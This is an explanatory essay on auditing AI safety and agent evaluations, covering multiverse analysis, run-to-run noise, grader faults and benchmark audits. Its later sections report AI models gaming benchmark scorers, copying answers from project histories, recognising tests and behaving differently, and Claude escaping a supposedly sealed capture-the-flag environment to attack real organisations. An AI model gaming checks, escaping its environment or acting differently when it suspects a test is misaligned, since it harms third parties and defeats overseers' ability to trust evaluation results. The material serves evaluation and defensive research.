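The oldest remedy is to settle exclusions and weights before seeing any results. For example, a team might commit to dropping a task only if the benchmark's own solution fails on the team's machines, and to checking this before any model attempts the task. Readers then have less reason to suspect the team of dropping tasks that would weaken its results. For a defence evaluation, the team should set the grader, exclusions and weights in advance but leave the attack free to adapt.

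A fixed choice can still be a bad one. METR applied the same penalty to every model, so it wasn't favouring any of them, but the time horizons were still wrong. And when something happens that a plan doesn't cover, someone has to use judgement.

Another remedy is a multiverse analysis, which reports the result for every reasonable combination of choices. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three weightings, two exclusion rules, two graders, three thresholds for success and two ways of treating crashed runs make 72 versions of one attack success rate. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) works through a study with 960 combinations. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which is about finding the decisions that matter most, includes an example with seven decisions and 1,728 combinations.

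A result that holds in nearly all the combinations is hard to dispute. The share in which it holds depends on which options the analyst included, so 60% of combinations does not mean a 60% chance that the result is true. A company could pad the list with options that make its defence look good. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can bury a real effect, and that there is no "correct" set of combinations. In the example with two attack families, a full report would give a range of 5.9% to 50%. Reporting that range is honest, but readers still have to decide which question they are asking.

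Publishing results for each family lets readers choose their own weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes systems in which users set the weights and see the ranking change. A developer can quote the weights that suit its product, but anyone else can try different ones.

Herndon and colleagues used a smaller version of multiverse analysis, a table showing the effect of each fault alone and together with the others. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 allow a similar table. The two entries marked "about" are calculated from METR's percentage changes.

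| Analysis | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 11h 59m | 7h 11m |
| Same slope for every model | about 8h 20m | about 5h 45m |
| Usual curve, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Same slope, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |

Separately, the three changes lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, about 30% and 36%. If their effects were independent, all three together would lower it to a little over 3 hours. The actual figure is 5 hours 36 minutes, because the changes partly correct the same exaggeration. An auditor who tested one change at a time would therefore have overestimated their combined effect. In the Reinhart and Rogoff case, the same method would have underestimated the combined effect, because the faults made each other worse.

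METR warns against relying heavily on the corrected figures because estimating the errors in task lengths involves a lot of guesswork. The table also has room for only a few choices, so someone has to decide which ones to show. Covering every combination of three yes-or-no choices takes eight entries, and covering ten takes 1,024.

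## Which faults a re-run can find in a modern AI evaluation

Re-running a modern AI evaluation often gives different results, whereas the Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet gives the same averages every time someone opens it. Many of these evaluations test an AI agent, which is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. In a typical test, the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the agent works for minutes or hours inside a simulated computer, and a second model grades the outcome. The company may have changed the agent's model since the original test, and the output of both models is partly random. Sceptics can reasonably argue that such a system is too complex and variable for anyone to check the way three economists checked the spreadsheet.

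They are largely right about re-running the whole system. But some parts of the system are as simple as a spreadsheet, and others need checks that have little to do with reproducing a number.

### What can go wrong in each layer

The table shows roughly which check would reveal which fault. A transcript is the record of everything the model wrote and did during a test, along with the replies from its tools.

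| Layer | Typical fault | Unchanged re-run | Reading the code | Reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | A task is impossible or its answer key is wrong | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Attack | The search goes in the wrong direction | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Model | The company has changed it since the test | If the effect is large | No | Sometimes |
| Test environment | A network that should be closed is open | Rarely | Only if the settings are included | Often |
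| Grader | It accepts empty or wrong answers | No | Often | Often |
| Averaging | The script skips a block of cases | No | Yes | No |
| Published figure | It came from different code | If the gap is large | No | No |
| Model's view of the situation | It recognises the test and behaves differently | No | No | Sometimes |

Re-running the code unchanged repeats most of these faults. This mainly shows when something changed between the original test and the new one, or when the published figure never came from the released code, as seems to have happened with Sabre's fourth version.

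Grader faults show how a number can be perfectly reproducible and mostly wrong. Suppose an attack really works in 1% of 500 cases. The grader catches 90% of the real successes but also flags 4% of the harmless replies. The measured attack success rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.04 ≈ 4.9%

A re-run would give about 4.9% again. If the grader is a language model, someone reading the code might find only sensible instructions. But the grader flagged only about 24 replies, and about 20 of them are harmless, so an auditor who reads them all will see the problem quickly. Successes the grader missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 476 replies.

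### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. On a shared server, the same prompt often produces different replies even when testers set the software to always take the most probable token, which should make the replies identical.

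The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In the standard arithmetic of most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues a different text.

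A re-run is much more likely to differ from the original when the task is long. If one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie to flip, a reply of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of changing. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens during a task will almost certainly diverge from its original run. Engineers can keep the additions in the same order on every run, though this usually slows the model down, but an outsider who calls a company's model over the internet can't.

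The software around the model also affects its score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that a model can look competent with one set of tools and helpless with another. It recommends that testers fix and disclose the versions of the operating system, the applications and the agent software, since scores aren't comparable otherwise. When a task uses the live web, they should also log which pages the agent retrieved, because those pages may have changed before anyone repeats the test.

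### How far apart two honest runs can be

An auditor therefore needs to know how large a gap between two runs has to be before it means anything. If an attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding in each of n cases, then 95% of the time two honest runs will differ by no more than about

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true success rate is 5%, two independent runs of 500 cases each will differ by chance by up to about 2.7 percentage points 95% of the time. A re-run that gave 7% would therefore be no reason to doubt a published 5%.

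Noise can hide smaller discrepancies. Suppose the authors changed a line while tidying their code for release, which raised the true rate from 5% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would need about 8,000 cases in each run. Repeating the 500-case re-run has limited benefit because the published figure still comes from a single noisy run. Even averaging a thousand re-runs would leave a margin of error of 1.9 points.

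The 2.7-point margin can be too wide when both runs use the same cases. Suppose the attack always works in 20 of the 500 cases, works half the time in another ten, and never works in the rest. The average success rate is still 5%, but only ten cases can vary, so two runs will usually be within 0.9 points of each other. Running the same test several times and publishing the spread would show how much the results vary. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve on published machine-learning results in the sciences, reports how much its scores vary between runs.

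The noise also affects reanalysis. An auditor who corrects a suspicious line of code and reruns the whole evaluation can't tell whether a one-point change came from the correction or from chance.

### Scoring the saved outputs again

If the testers saved every reply, an auditor can avoid this problem by running the grader and the averaging script on the saved replies instead of calling the model again. A grader that follows fixed rules will give the same verdicts each time, so any change in the result comes from the line the auditor altered. A grader that is itself a model may give different verdicts, but if the testers saved its original verdicts too, the auditor can reproduce the averaging exactly.

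Suppose an averaging script stops 25 cases too early, much as Reinhart and Rogoff's formula stopped five countries too early, and the missing cases include ten of the 25 successful attacks. The script reports 15 successes in 475 cases, or 3.2%, when the correct figure is 25 in 500, or 5%. Re-running the whole evaluation with the same script repeats the error. Correcting the script and collecting new replies might well give 5%, but a change of 1.8 points would be within the normal variation between two correct runs. Applying the corrected script to the saved verdicts shows that the script error accounts for the whole 1.8 points.

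Recomputing a score from saved verdicts is closer to what Herndon and his two colleagues did than a full re-run would be. They could not generate the economic data again, so they redid the arithmetic on each country's yearly growth figures in the spreadsheet. Saved verdicts correspond to those figures, and a script that averages them is usually no more complicated than a spreadsheet.

A score alone also doesn't show why an agent failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends that testers publish the agent's actions, screenshots, tool results and timestamps with the scores, and first work out whether each failure came from the task, the recorded evidence, the grader or the agent. In its own audit, 39.3% of failures came from not checking work and responding to feedback, 35.2% from planning, and 13.9% from carrying out actions or locating things on the screen. In a defence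 evaluation, the same records would show whether an attack failed because the defence stopped it or because a web page didn't load.

Saved outputs can't show what a stronger attack would have achieved, because the model never replied to that attack. They are also much less useful if a company keeps the transcripts secret.

### What benchmark audits have found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) carried out one of the broadest audits of tests for AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They examined 17 widely used benchmarks, drew up a checklist and applied it to ten of them. The checklist covers whether an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and whether a passing grade means that the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults of the first kind, seven had faults of the second,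 and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

Several of the faults had large effects on scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Effect of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Customer service | An agent that returned empty replies scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent could score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | Scores were 31 points too high |
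| WebArena | Use of websites | Scores were 5.2% too high |
| CVE-Bench | Cyberattacks | Using the checklist removed 33 points of overestimation |

The τ-bench result is the most instructive for people who test defences. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader counted an empty reply as a refusal, so an agent that did nothing beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. Running the do-nothing agent exposed the fault, whereas re-running the GPT-4o agent would probably have given about 35% again and raised no suspicion.

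Defence evaluations are even more biased towards systems that do nothing. An agent that crashes at the start of every task will never obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email, so a broken agent can appear perfectly secure. Testers can detect this by also measuring the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, and by checking how a system that returns nothing would score.

KernelBench had a subtler fault. It checked AI-written programs by comparing their output with a correct program's on random inputs, but those inputs didn't cover enough cases. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the general problem with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. An auditor might miss this fault when reading the grader, because the comparison itself is correct.

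Errors can also lower scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format made performance look 5.3% worse than it was. SWE-bench Verified has errors in both directions. OpenAI's audit found that some of its tests reject correct solutions, while other researchers, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that agents had passed 5.2% of its tasks without writing a correct fix. These errors may partly cancel in the average across models, but they needn't cancel for any particular model, and a re-run reproduces both kinds of error.

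### Passing a test without doing the task

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, describes BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its weak points and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. On ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws, produced a working exploit for each benchmark and reached a near-perfect score on nine.

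Many of these flaws come from failing to separate the agent from the system that grades it. In SWE-bench, for instance, the tests run inside the same isolated computer as the agent's code, so that code can interfere with the results the grader accepts. In other benchmarks, the agent could access the correct answers or write text that swayed the model grading it.

An exploit shows that a model can score highly without the ability being tested, but not that any published score was obtained that way. Wang and colleagues report, however, that IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the projects' own histories. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%. They also cite METR's finding that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited the scoring in more than 30% of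 evaluation runs.

Only the transcripts can show how a particular model passed. They need careful reading, because an agent may try to exploit the grader but then solve the task honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an audit of coding benchmarks that distinguishes attempted exploits from those that earned the pass. The paper also warns that flaws that were harmless when a benchmark was new can become exploitable as agents improve. A benchmark that passed an audit in 2024 may therefore need another now, even if its code has not changed.

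Repairs seem feasible where the basic design is sound. Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack in a loop, patching each flaw and attacking again. On four benchmarks, the share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and the desktop-computing benchmark OSWorld, the share fell to zero within three rounds, though a better attacker might still find exploits.

### An open network in a sealed test

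The most serious evaluation fault that came to light in 2026 was in the test environment, and nobody found it by repeating a test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched its own records for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, affecting three organisations.

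The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to an outside firm called Irregular, had a live connection. The two companies had misunderstood each other. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. In four runs, it extracted credentials or reached a database of real records.

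An auditor who read Anthropic's prompt would have been falsely reassured that there was no internet connection. A re-run would also have been a poor check. The problem appeared in only six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 500 would have had about a 2% chance of including one of them. Repeating the test that accounted for four of the six might well have shown the problem, but only by attacking the same company again. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before starting would have revealed the fault in seconds.

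The transcripts had contained evidence of the earliest incidents since April. Anthropic identified these three incidents within a day of starting its review on 23 July.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, explains why nobody had noticed. The company had relied mainly on the environment's configuration, and for most evaluations it had run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. A company that reviews a random 5% of its transcripts has about a one in four chance of catching at least one of six bad runs.

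When Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations, it found more misconfigured environments that models had taken advantage of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Monitoring can also fail when people misjudge the warnings. In reviews of its training environments, which share many of the same weaknesses, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms.

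Besides causing harm, these faults may have distorted the scores. If Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, a failed run was weak evidence about its ability to break into one. An agent that can't complete a test by the intended route is also more likely to try unintended ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. A re-run gives the model the same clues that it is in a test and will probably get the same behaviour, so the published figure can be stable and still be a poor guide to what the model does in ordinary use.

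Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and another model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

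cheema's main complaint is that the 43% doesn't show how much recognising the test changed the results. Suppose, for example, that a model recognises the test in 43% of cases and behaves perfectly in all of them. If it misbehaves in 3.5% of the remaining cases, the test will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 2%. This example assumes that recognising a test improves the model's behaviour, and Anthropic has published little on either the direction or the size of the effect.

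A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. The July incidents suggest that the second can happen. Claude attacked real systems partly because it believed they were part of an exercise. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be unacceptable, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package.

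Checking the code can't show which of these dominates. Transcripts help when the model writes that it may be in a test, but it doesn't always do so. A more direct method is to change the clues, for example by removing an obviously fictional company name, and measure whether the behaviour changes, but this requires a new experiment rather than a re-run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

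### Checking the parts

The complexity objection is thus a strong one against whole re-runs, which are expensive and noisy and repeat most faults. In the July case, a re-run could also have caused further damage. But complexity also creates more places where a mistake can go unnoticed, which makes it more important to check the parts that an auditor can isolate. An auditor can check the averaging script using only saved verdicts, a grader using replies that people have already judged, an attack program using a target known to be weak, and an environment by making a few attempts to do what it should prevent.

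Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It notes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model did better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. It also defines the question behind a safety evaluation as whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. That can be harder to grade than a coding problem. For example, a question about a drug dose may be innocent but a wrong answer could still be dangerous, so the grader has to judge the reply rather than just check for a refusal.

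The practices that Anthropic now asks of outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards are more concrete:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, unless the test requires it.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment.
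- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

A firm could follow all five without reproducing a published number. *Automating ML for Science* adds a safeguard for scoring. A separate agent computes each score by running a standard program on data the tested agent can't reach. Another agent reads every transcript for signs of cheating, and the researchers compared its judgement with that of humans.

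Outsiders can check the parts of an evaluation only if they know what those parts were. For tests of safeguards, OpenAI asks evaluators to report which configuration they tested, how they tried to draw out the strongest attack, what software they used and how much effort they allowed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), says disclosure should let other evaluators replicate an evaluation "or the methods it employs", where feasible. Replicating the methods is often more realistic when the model has changed or the company has retired it.

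Even a flawless set of checks can leave problems with how a result is interpreted. Batalis gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in laboratory protocols. That isn't direct evidence that the model could help a person rescue a failed experiment. The inference would need a different test, even if all the code were correct.

Checking each part separately can miss faults that appear only when the parts are combined. In July, Anthropic's prompt described a sealed environment, but Irregular's machines ran with an open connection. The fault was the mismatch, so a review of either alone might have found nothing wrong. For this reason, Wang and colleagues end their 30-question checklist with trial attacks on the complete evaluation before its release. A short run of the whole system is therefore worth doing even when it is far too small to confirm the published rate. A dozen cases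 are enough to check whether the agent can reach its target, whether the network is closed and whether the grader's verdicts match what happened.
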